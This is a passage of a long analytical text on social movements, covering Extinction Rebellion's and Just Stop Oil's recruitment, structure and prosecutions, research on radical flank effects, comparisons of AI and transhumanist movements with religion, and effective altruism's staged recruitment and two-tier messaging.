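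XR had recruited many newcomers. About 10% of its protesters had never been on a demonstration before, twice the share at the earlier marches, and about half had been on five or fewer. Of the 94 people the researchers watched plead guilty in court, only two had a previous conviction for protest. XR's protesters still came from the same part of society as earlier environmentalists. About 85% had or were studying for a degree, and around two-thirds called themselves middle class. Only one person felt closest to the Conservative Party, although Hallam had wanted a movement that appealed to the right as well as the left.

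The way they joined is more surprising, because sociologists have usually found that people need close ties to other activists before they take part in risky protest, as McAdam did with the Freedom Summer volunteers. About a fifth of XR's protesters said they had come alone. Only 19% said that anyone had specifically asked them to come, although 42% had heard about the protest from friends or acquaintances. Two defendants who had never met realised, while watching police footage in court, that they had been sitting next to each other in the road when the police arrested them.

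Ties formed quickly afterwards. In April, only 6% of respondents named fellow members as their most important source of information about the protest, and 32% named social media. By October, the figures were 28% and 20%. About 85% of the October protesters took part in a local XR group. A dramatic public message can therefore bring strangers to a first protest, and friendships help to explain which of them return.

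Saunders and colleagues surveyed only people who came to the protests, so their results cannot show why others heard the talk and stayed at home, whereas McAdam could compare volunteers with people who withdrew. The consequences of arrest must have put some people off. Even a minor conviction can appear on employers' background checks for work with children. The movement hoped to recruit across race and class, but 90% of the people arrested in April described themselves as white. Older people seem to have been more willing to risk arrest. People aged 65 and over were 8% of those interviewed at the two protests but 15% of the defendants, and several told the court that they were acting for young people who could not risk a criminal record.

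### Are leaderless groups accountable?

The American feminist Jo Freeman took part in the women's liberation movement of the 1960s, whose small discussion groups rejected leaders and formal rules. In *The tyranny of structurelessness*, Freeman (1970) argued that there is "no such thing as a structureless group". People who spend time together always develop some way of deciding things. If they write no rules, those who are friends with the right people make the decisions. These friends talk between meetings, trust one another's judgement and arrive having half made up their minds, even if they are not plotting anything. Newcomers cannot challenge them, because officially there is no leadership to challenge.

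Freeman proposed an alternative to ordinary hierarchy in which groups choose particular people for particular tasks, make them answer to those who chose them, spread authority widely, rotate jobs at a sensible pace and share information and resources. The anarchist writer Cathy Levine attacked Freeman's essay in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974), which defended small voluntary groups and called Freeman's account of them destructive. Levine had a point about groups formed for friendship and discussion, and Freeman agreed that a loose structure suited them. Their disagreement matters more when a group acts publicly in the name of thousands of other people.

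Earth First! closely fits Freeman's warning about a member who controls something that everyone needs, such as a printing press. Foreman held no office in 1990, but many supporters still treated him as their leader, and his friends controlled the only newspaper that reached the whole movement. Readers could send angry letters but had no vote, and when they complained, the staff replied that the paper was an independent voice and had never been the movement's official newsletter.

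To stop anyone from taking over the paper again, the winning faction created seven paid editorial posts, some lasting only one issue, and barred anyone from working on more than six issues out of eight. Freeman had also warned that people who rotate too quickly never learn the job. Lee reports that the quality of the paper fell and the system came close to chaos. In 1991 the paper published an article that appeared to encourage shooting hunters, and Bari and Cherney cancelled their subscriptions.

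XR had learned from some of these problems. In what it called a "self-organising system", teams known as circles had written mandates setting out what they could decide on their own, and named people took on particular roles. This structure meets several of Freeman's conditions, and it let XR grow quickly because local groups did not have to wait for permission. But anyone who accepted XR's ten principles could act in its name, and ordinary supporters had no general right to elect or remove the people who ran the national circles.

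The weakness of this arrangement became obvious on 17 October 2019, when a few activists stopped rush-hour trains at stations in east London. At Canning Town, angry commuters dragged a man off the roof of a train. Most of the supporters who voted in an informal online poll beforehand had opposed any such action, but no one had the authority to forbid it. The activists acted openly and police arrested them on the spot, so a court could try them, but they had never had to answer to the many XR supporters whose reputation they damaged.

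Loose structures can also exhaust people. When nobody assigns the work, the most willing volunteers tend to take on too much, and XR's volunteers were also dealing with arrests, trials and a frightening message. XR promoted a "regenerative culture" of rest and mutual care, and its wellbeing teams waited outside police stations for people to come out, but burnout still became a common complaint among organisers. It is hard to know how many people left because of it, since XR had no membership list. The pandemic also stopped mass gatherings in 2020. At the end of 2022 XR announced that it would move away from public disruption.

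### Just Stop Oil and the video call

Hallam and others had by then helped to start Just Stop Oil, which launched in 2022 with one main demand, that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. It needed far fewer people than XR because it chose targets that were certain to attract attention. Two of its activists threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in October 2022, and others interrupted Wimbledon. They gave their names and waited for the police. Similar groups often received some of their money from the Climate Emergency Fund, an American organisation.

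Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, counted mentions in the British press over three years and found that Just Stop Oil received considerably more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or XR. In April 2023 XR held a peaceful gathering in London at least a hundred times larger than Just Stop Oil's biggest protest, but received less coverage that month than Just Stop Oil. Newspapers filed Just Stop Oil stories mostly under civil unrest and crime, however, and the *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in almost a third of its articles about the group.

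Forty-five supporters climbed the gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, on four successive days in November 2022, and the police stopped the traffic. Prosecutors estimated the economic cost at more than £765,000. The organisers had recruited volunteers on a Zoom call a few days earlier. A journalist from *The Sun* posed as a supporter to join the call and gave her recording to the police. In July 2024 a jury convicted Hallam and four others of conspiring to cause a public nuisance. The judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison and the others to four years each. The organisers of the 1962 Wethersfield protest had received eighteen months at most.

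In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced all five sentences. It cut Hallam's to four years, two others to three years and the remaining two to 30 months. The court found the original terms excessive and said that judges should take conscientious motives into account, but it accepted that people who organise this sort of protest can go to prison for years.

Just Stop Oil announced later that month that it would end its disruptive protests. It said it had won, because the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues found that the group had helped push the licences up the political agenda, although this does not prove it changed Labour's policy. The announcement came three weeks after the appeal judgment, so the prison terms may also have influenced the decision.

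Two laws have made open planning much more dangerous. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 set a maximum of ten years in prison for intentionally or recklessly causing a public nuisance, which can include seriously obstructing the public. The Public Order Act 2023 created further offences, such as attaching oneself to an object or interfering with major roads and railways. A person can be guilty of conspiracy by agreeing to commit an offence, even if they never go near the road. People can still plan a lawful march or argue in general terms for civil disobedience, but if they agree on a particular blockade during an open call that is recorded, the recording can become the main evidence against them. In March 2025 police entered a Quaker meeting house in London and arrested six women at a meeting of another protest group, Youth Demand, on suspicion of conspiracy to cause a public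 nuisance.

Supporters of the tougher approach can reply that drivers stuck on the M25 had not agreed to the disruption, and that organisers are more responsible for a blockade than the volunteers they recruit. Courts are also the proper place to hold lawbreakers to account, as Gandhi's followers accepted. But in practice the law now penalises openness, because planning the same blockade in secret is equally illegal but harder to prove. A group that still intends to break the law therefore has a reason to hide its meetings. It would then lose much of the benefit of openness, including the chance for newcomers to hear the plan and object to it.

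### Do radicals help or harm moderates?

The sociologist Herbert Haines first studied radical flank effects systematically in the American civil rights movement, where donations to moderate organisations rose as more militant ones appeared. His *Radical Flank Effects* defines them as effects that can help or harm the reputation and success of moderates. Historical cases cannot easily settle whether help or harm is more common. A radical group may make a moderate one look reasonable, but people may also turn to radical tactics because moderates are already attracting all the support.

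Experiments can separate these possibilities. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about a group that used either peaceful or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical group damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

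| Rating of the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Support, climate | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

The moderate group gained support each time, but only slightly. The two experiments used different scales, so the last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the better comparison. Radical tactics produced the gain, whereas a radical aim, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, had little effect. The radical group itself lost much more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment its support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate group's gain.

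Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil's M25 protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53% within two weeks, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. This is good evidence that the protests did not damage Friends of the Earth in the short run, but weaker evidence that they helped it, because the whole country had heard about the protests and so there was no comparison group.

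Other research suggests that disruption makes activists unpopular without turning people against climate policy. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each around Just Stop Oil's first big protests in the spring of 2022. Support for Just Stop Oil's protests fell to 18.1%, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), while support for climate policies did not fall. Jarren Nylund and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Australian studies, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). One had only 178 participants, all psychology students, so it could easily have missed a small loss of support for the wider movement.

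Some results are negative. In six experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters' causes, which included animal rights and opposition to abortion. A more recent paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, reports lower support for climate policies as well. These results conflict with the positive ones less than they seem to, because the studies often measure different things. A person can dislike protesters who block a road, and think worse of climate protest in general, but still prefer Friends of the Earth to them.

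The effect on moderates probably depends on whether the public can tell the two groups apart. Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the radicals and the moderates back to back, which sharpened the contrast. They expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps become a loss, if opponents persuade people that the groups are the same. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radicals. Opponents try to link the two groups. Berglund and colleagues found the British government and right-leaning newspapers trying to do this with Just Stop Oil and the Labour Party.

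This is a problem for any movement that lets everyone use its name. Friends of the Earth had its own name, staff and record, so it could benefit from the contrast with Just Stop Oil. The XR supporters who had opposed the train protest had no separate organisation for the public to prefer.

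## How scholars compare technological movements with religion

Lee called Earth First! millenarian because of its members' beliefs about the collapse of industrial civilisation. Scholars have also compared religion with movements whose hopes or fears centre on rockets, robots and artificial intelligence. Some compare beliefs, as Lee mostly did. Others look at how a movement organises itself or what it does for its members, such as giving them a community and a purpose. A movement can resemble a religion in one of these ways but not in the others.

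### Spaceflight as a social movement

The American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who with Rodney Stark proposed the definitions of sect and cult described earlier, argued in a 1976 book that early space technology owed more to a social movement than to ordinary commercial, military or scientific motives. He restated the argument in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited*, an essay that NASA published in 2002.

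In Bainbridge's account, thinkers such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia and Robert Goddard in the United States first worked on similar ideas independently. Their readers then formed loose networks and, in several countries, small volunteer societies. Wernher von Braun and Sergei Korolev took the movement on what Bainbridge calls a "military detour" by winning the support of the German and Soviet governments. Finally, governments absorbed the movement into their space programmes.

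Later historians gave more weight to the German war machine and to the Soviet Union's faith in technology. Bainbridge replied that they had focused on later phases, but accepted that the point at which institutions took over was debatable. The two accounts are compatible, since enthusiasts could have started the work and armies could have funded it later.

Bainbridge saw religion as a possible source of motivation for settling other planets. He doubted that ordinary motives would ever be enough, because satellites and robot probes already meet most practical needs. He also found little hope in public opinion, since the share of Americans who wanted more money for space rose only from 7.8% in 1973 to 10.8% in 1998. Religious movements can inspire people to attempt what seems unreasonable, but they tend to prefer supernatural methods. For example, a Hare Krishna book on visiting other planets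 recommended chanting.

Bainbridge therefore proposed a movement of his own, Starbase, which would record people's personalities and one day revive them on other worlds. Only people who had contributed to the project would earn another life, an extreme version of the private rewards that Olson thought could overcome free riding. The proposal makes Bainbridge an advocate as well as an analyst, and by 2002 he had written software with 15,600 questions for recording a personality.

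### Heaven without God

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared the beliefs in popular books on robotics and AI with those of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. He found three features in both: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they could live there in purified bodies.

His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both complained that human bodies learn slowly and die soon. They expected machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence very quickly, at a moment they called the Singularity. They also expected people to "upload" their minds by copying them into computers, where they could live for ever. In these books evolution guarantees that the new world will come, as God does in the older texts.

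In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) applied the historian David Chidester's term "authentic fake" to these beliefs. The term describes practices that are fraudulent as religion but still give people a community and a sense of transcendence. Geraci argued that such beliefs deserve study whether or not they are plausible, because they affect public debate and funding. For example, Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report.

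The evidence on how far the beliefs had spread is mixed. In Geraci's survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of these books, but he recruited respondents partly through a robotics website, so they may not have been typical. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the claims, and practical work such as building a firefighting robot does not require a belief in uploading.

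The writers Geraci studied were also mostly optimists. People who warn that AI could kill everyone also expect very powerful machines, but see no guarantee of a good outcome. Ancient apocalyptic writers assured the faithful that God would win, whereas people who campaign against a dangerous technology usually think the outcome is undecided, which is why campaigning seems worthwhile.

### Hope, fear and bad judgement

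In March 2016 the anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. Transhumanists want technology to transform the human condition. About sixty people came, most of them young men. One speaker called for technology to phase out suffering and told the academics present to do more than write journal articles. In a session for newcomers, Singler suggested that the group's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like religious talk about God, which the others strongly denied.

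She also studied the rationalist forum LessWrong, where a user called Roko posted a thought experiment in 2010. He argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. The site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned the topic and said the post had caused some readers psychological damage. The ban helped make the thought experiment, known as "Roko's basilisk", famous.

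Singler compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward and punishment are infinite. She treated the basilisk as implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that work like religion for the people who hold them. Most of the forum's users would not have described themselves this way, since 84% of those who answered a question on religion in its 2016 survey held no religious views. Her work shows that religious patterns of hope and fear can appear among atheists, but not how common those patterns are. Many users may never have taken the basilisk seriously.

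The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist who helped to lead the World Transhumanist Association, asked how such patterns affect judgement. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) noted that political outlook influences how people see fairly mundane risks, such as handguns or nuclear power. He thought that risks to the whole species trigger deeper biases. According to Hughes, millennial thinking can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a catastrophe, and to respond with fatalism or unsuitable remedies. For example, someone who trusts in inevitable progress may ignore a real danger, and someone certain of doom may see no point in acting.

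Others place their hopes in a few saviours. Hughes put Yudkowsky's research institute in this "messianic" category. The institute planned to protect humanity by building a friendly superintelligence, which Hughes called magical thinking. He wanted people to recognise these biases so they could separate well-grounded estimates of risk from the cultural assumptions around them, and he did not conclude that the danger was imaginary.

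Survey research gives this approach some support. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. Petrova's (2026) *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* likewise reports that people's specific beliefs about the end predict whether they want to prevent global crises or ignore them. These findings concern the general public, so they are only indirect evidence about activists. They do suggest that "apocalyptic" is too broad a category to predict much by itself, since believing that humans could cause the end has different effects from believing that God will.

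### Seven ideologies under one name

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the more ambitious claim that seven schools of thought form one "bundle". They call it TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want humanity to spread through space and become new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon. "Rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

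*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, uses the argument to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity through selective breeding. According to Silva's summary in *Whose Safety?* (2026), they also hold that the bundle resembles Christianity in offering a choice between utopia and apocalypse. On this view, believers treat the danger of such a powerful technology as a reason to build it first rather than to stop.

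The seven certainly have people in common. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later wrote the paper that helped establish the study of existential risk. The investor Peter Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute and other transhumanist projects. Some evidence also supports the link to eugenics. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk discussed "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent ones. Bostrom also apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had written in 1996. Ali, in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier criticised Geraci for studying religion without considering its connections to race.

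In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replied that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of its participants. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he thinks it would kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. They can have this argument only because both expect AI to transform the world. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech. Both writers have a stake in the dispute, since Brennan is close to the rationalists and effective altruists and Torres is a former longtermist.

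A shared premise or founder is weak evidence of a single movement. Catholics and Protestants share much history and scripture, yet they fought wars against each other. Collective identity is a better test, but the evidence for it here is poor. In 2009 libertarian and singularitarian transhumanists campaigned to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association and pushed out its left wing, to which Hughes belonged. Thiel has since turned against the cause he once funded. According to Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, he said in lectures in San Francisco in 2025 that the Antichrist would be a figure like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

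Globaia, in a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of them, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of the connection. Gebru and Torres could still make the narrower claim that these ideas drive the race to build AGI, even if no united movement does. Researchers could test this by asking the founders, funders and staff of AI companies what they believe, and by checking whether the believers make different decisions from colleagues who mainly want money or scientific prestige. The published case relies mostly on texts and affiliations, which show that these people had access to the ideas but not how much the ideas influenced their decisions.

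### Does a religious shape make a warning false?

Critics often conflate the claims that a movement's story follows the pattern of an apocalypse, that its members behave like a sect, and that its beliefs are false. The first two could both be true even if the movement's warning is correct.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets out six stages of a millenarian story: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Fears about superintelligence seem to fit all six, and Thelot infers from this that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

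Two things weaken Thelot's comparison with religion. It takes the hope of escaping the body from the optimists and the threat of extinction from the pessimists, so there may be no one who believes the whole story. The template is also very flexible, because almost any warning that comes with a proposed remedy will contain a flawed present, a danger and a better future. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue, scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment, involves a real danger.

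The atomic scientists told a story of this kind too. The manifesto that Bertrand Russell read out in 1955 used religious language to describe the danger from working hydrogen bombs. It ended by offering humanity a choice between a new paradise and universal death.

Sect-like behaviour does not make a belief false. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of a movement that had wrongly expected Christ to return in 1844, but they also rejected tobacco for religious reasons, generations before medical researchers showed that it causes lung cancer. Dismissing their advice on tobacco because of the failed prophecy would have been a serious mistake.

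A group's sect-like behaviour can still be evidence against the danger it warns of, but only if such groups form more often around imaginary dangers than around real ones. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and suppose sect-like groups form around 30% of real dangers and 60% of imaginary ones. Learning that such a group has formed should lower this person's estimate to about 5%, which would still be alarming if the danger is extinction. Nobody knows the true rates, and a real emergency would presumably also make some people intense, demanding and impatient with outsiders.

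Another argument appeals to the long record of failed predictions. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. This record is good evidence against using scripture to predict when the world will end, but it is weaker evidence about extinction in general, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction.

It is more informative to check what a movement predicts about events before the catastrophe. During the conference that Singler attended, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and one speaker was pleased because he had won a bet about when a computer would do this. One successful bet proves little about superintelligence. But if people make many such predictions, others can judge them by how accurate those predictions are, regardless of whether they resemble a church.

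Grba's critique is strongest on particular arguments. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A fair and sustainable society that stopped making major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, alongside nuclear holocaust. This makes a hope about the future part of the definition of danger, which is the sort of bias that Hughes warned about. Rejecting the definition doesn't make AI safe, though, and people who reject it could still fear that AI will kill them.

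Grba's broader claims are less persuasive. He writes that one can usually replace "superintelligence" in these stories with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This fails when a story mentions the chips and electricity that a superintelligence would need. He also argues that researchers cannot predict machine superintelligence because they have no precise definition of intelligence, but AlphaGo's programmers did not need one to build a system that beat Lee Sedol at Go. Grba does accept that existential risk studies and effective altruism are "not monolithic".

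Objections to loose comparisons with religion predate the debate about AI. Scholars have described many political ideologies as "secular apocalyptic thought", a label to which the political theorist Judith Shklar and the philosopher Hans Blumenberg both objected. *Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* renews their complaint that the concept was often used as a rhetorical weapon, and warns that it now covers so much that it risks becoming meaningless.

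The comparison with religion is most useful for suggesting where to look for a movement's possible errors. For example, strict groups tend to lose their doubters, so an outsider could ask what happened to the last member who publicly lowered their estimate of the danger.

### Which marks of a sect have researchers measured?

Sociologists usually recognise a sect by its tension with society, its strictness, its claim to exclusive truth and its control over members who want to leave. Critics attribute all four traits to technological movements, but researchers have measured some much more thoroughly than others.

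Tension with society has received the most attention, and the evidence is mixed. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers on AI safety, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Silva also cites a co-authorship study that found the two fields largely separate. This is evidence of a boundary between two groups of researchers, but the gap in subject matter comes partly from Silva's definitions. The model had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics already included discrimination and other harms to people.

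In the same data, AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, which would be surprising for a group in high tension with its profession. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places. Grba mainly criticises existential-risk scholars for being too close to technology companies and governments. Benton Johnson defines a sect as a group that rejects its surroundings, so critics who call the same people both a sect and an establishment need to specify which surroundings they mean.

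There is much less evidence on strictness. None of the works discussed here counts a technological movement's demands, as Sosis and Bressler did for communes. Critics point to single practices, such as the pledge by some effective altruists to give away a tenth of their income. Many churches ask for as much, and a demanding practice that most supporters ignore is weak evidence that the whole movement is strict.

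Surveys offer some evidence on whether these movements claim exclusive truth, and it mostly suggests that they don't. In a survey of the World Transhumanist Association, only a minority of members believed the Singularity would come by 2050. Brennan describes similar variety among effective altruists and rationalists, some of whom work on preventing pandemics, donate for malaria nets and doubt the more exotic arguments. But agreement on doctrine is only part of claiming exclusive truth. A group could tolerate many opinions and still believe that only its own members know how to think, and opinion surveys would not show that.

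How much a group controls whether members can leave matters most to the people involved, but it is what researchers have measured least. Leaving is much harder for an employee who lives with colleagues than for someone who only reads LessWrong. To compare movements, researchers would need to know how many people leave each year, what they lose by leaving and how former friends treat them. The evidence so far is mainly testimony about particular organisations, which can establish that abuse happened in one group but not how common it is across a movement.

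### Groups that accept the label

A few groups welcome the comparison with religion. Theta Noir, a small collective, awaits a superintelligence that it calls MENA and openly presents this as a spiritual practice, with rituals and chants. The engineer Anthony Levandowski registered Way of the Future as a church to promote a godhead based on AI. The Mormon Transhumanist Association sees life-extending technologies as a fulfilment of Mormon prophecy. These groups expect advanced technology to bring salvation or transcendence, so they are a poor guide to people who campaign against extinction.

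Geraci observed that most transhumanists prefer to call their organisations philosophical or scientific. In the association's 2007 survey, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Singularitarians often angrily reject the religious label, saying that they rely on evidence and regard the outcome as uncertain.

American courts do not let groups decide for themselves whether they are religions. In a 1979 case, the defenders of Transcendental Meditation argued that it was not a religion, and lost. One judge proposed asking whether a belief system addresses ultimate questions, offers a comprehensive set of answers, and has outward signs such as ceremonies or clergy. Isaac Barnes May, writing for Canopy Forum, applied this test to effective altruism and rationalism and concluded that their beliefs are religious in the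 legal sense. He admitted that the outward signs were the hardest condition to meet, and relied on practices such as the giving pledge and cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. For the other two conditions, he relied heavily on the idea that we live in a computer simulation, which nobody has to accept to join either community.

May thought some of the believers' ideas were useful, and he did not argue that their warnings about AI are false. He wanted policymakers to know when their experts belong to the same community, much as they would want to know that a bioethicist is writing as a Catholic. That proposal would make sense even if the community were not religious.

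The label is also a poor guide to how a group treats its members. A self-declared church can ask only for an occasional visit to its website, while a research group that considers itself entirely secular can take over its members' lives. The most serious accusations of cult-like conduct around AI concern Leverage Research and the Zizians, neither of which presented itself as a church.

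## Effective altruism: staged recruitment and two kinds of message

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took its name in 2011 and became known for comparing charities that help the world's poorest people. It has also supplied much of the money and many of the staff for work on AI risk. Critics say it attracted people by promoting malaria nets and then steered them towards AI. Its defenders say people changed their minds as they learned more.

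The movement grew out of two projects that began in 2007. In New York, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence such as randomised trials. In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. He and William MacAskill launched it in 2009. In 2011, MacAskill and Ben Todd started the careers service 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, began as a GiveWell project to explore riskier grants. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

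### From a student group to a job in AI

A student might read MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* and then join a university group's introductory "fellowship", a reading course with weekly discussions. The organiser may suggest a conference, where the student meets people who work on AI risk. An adviser at 80,000 Hours can discuss career options, and a grant can cover a few months of retraining. The student may end up on an AI company's safety team, at a research institute or, through a funded fellowship, in a congressional office.

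In the movement's 2024 survey, 59.2% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, up from about 20% ten years earlier. Excluding respondents who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, the figure was still 53.2%. The service first became known for advising students to take well-paid jobs and donate much of their pay. By 2022 its top recommendations included careers in AI research and AI policy, and in 2025 it announced that advanced AI would be its main focus.

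Friends bring fewer people into effective altruism than they did into most of the religious groups that Snow and his colleagues compared. Only 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, while 15.8% named 80,000 Hours and 12.7% a book, article or blog post. Friendship seems to matter more later, as it did in Extinction Rebellion. Among highly engaged respondents, 60.9% called personal contact important to their involvement, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. Engaged people have had more chances to meet one another, which explains part of this gap.

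Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are, since anyone can adopt the label. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts the people who use its own programmes. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, give these figures:

| Stage | What counts, for example | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively involved | Attending a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
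| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global, the main conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Actualising impact | Holding a job the Centre considers high-impact | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

The growth followed two years of moderate decline. Anyone who reaches the third stage also counts in the first two, so in 2025 there were roughly twelve people exploring for each one committing. The last row covers people who had used the Centre's programmes in the previous three years and listed a suitable job on LinkedIn. Li and colleagues do not claim that the programmes got them those jobs.

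Money can move people through the stages of recruitment much faster. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, describes a 17-year-old who, after about a year of involvement, had gained work experience at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and won a $50,000 fellowship and a scholarship covering an entire degree. Another grant paid for the teenager to leave school early and study for exams at the movement's Oxford offices. This is one case, from 2022, when funding was at its most generous. But a teenager who owes their education, work experience and lodging to one movement has a lot to lose by falling out with it.

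Recruiting others also appeals to people who want to do as much good as possible. *Now what?*, a LessWrong post on building the field of AI safety, describes what it jokingly calls the "pyramid scheme argument", that someone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The post points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

### Poverty in public, AI among members

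Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part in them. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836, including 1,197 from three forums. She also compared old versions of websites and traced grants. She did not interview members, because the movement's leading organisations coached people on how to talk to outsiders, and she expected forum posts to be more candid.

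Gleiberman concluded that effective altruism had used two kinds of message from the start. The public heard about poverty and, less often, farm animals through books, talks and newspaper columns. On the forums, leaders and committed members discussed existential risk, particularly from AI. Both kinds of message used the same phrases. To newcomers, "impartiality" meant caring about people however far away they lived, but to committed members it also meant caring about people who would live millions of years from now. Newcomers associated "evidence and reason" with randomised trials, while committed members associated it with estimates of expected value.

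Her main evidence is the "funnel model", which the Centre for Effective Altruism borrowed from marketing and published in 2018. It divides people into an audience, followers, participants, contributors and a core. Most people who enter at the top leave along the way, which the Centre called "leakage". People at the top of the funnel found poverty the easiest subject to understand, while AI appealed more to people further down. Simmel observed that secret societies also admit newcomers in stages, but a newcomer to effective altruism could skip ahead by reading the forum.

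Some of the posts she found are very frank. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can approved of the new careers service talking about "lives saved" in public while letting "hardcore members hear about x-risk". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA", because sending money to Africa was the only thing people would immediately recognise as good. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who favoured AI charities, agreed that year that supporters should keep fairly quiet about AI in public.

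Others objected, including Ozy Brennan, who later replied to Gebru and Torres. Brennan complained that people who donated only to AI risk were writing introductions to effective altruism full of examples about poverty. Jan Kulveit, who joined the movement in 2016, was happy to work on AI but uneasy about the gap between the public material and what its core members believed. With some exaggeration, he compared it to "a conspiracy or a church". By 2019, one of the movement's guides advised members to mention AI early so that newcomers wouldn't feel they had fallen for a "bait and switch".

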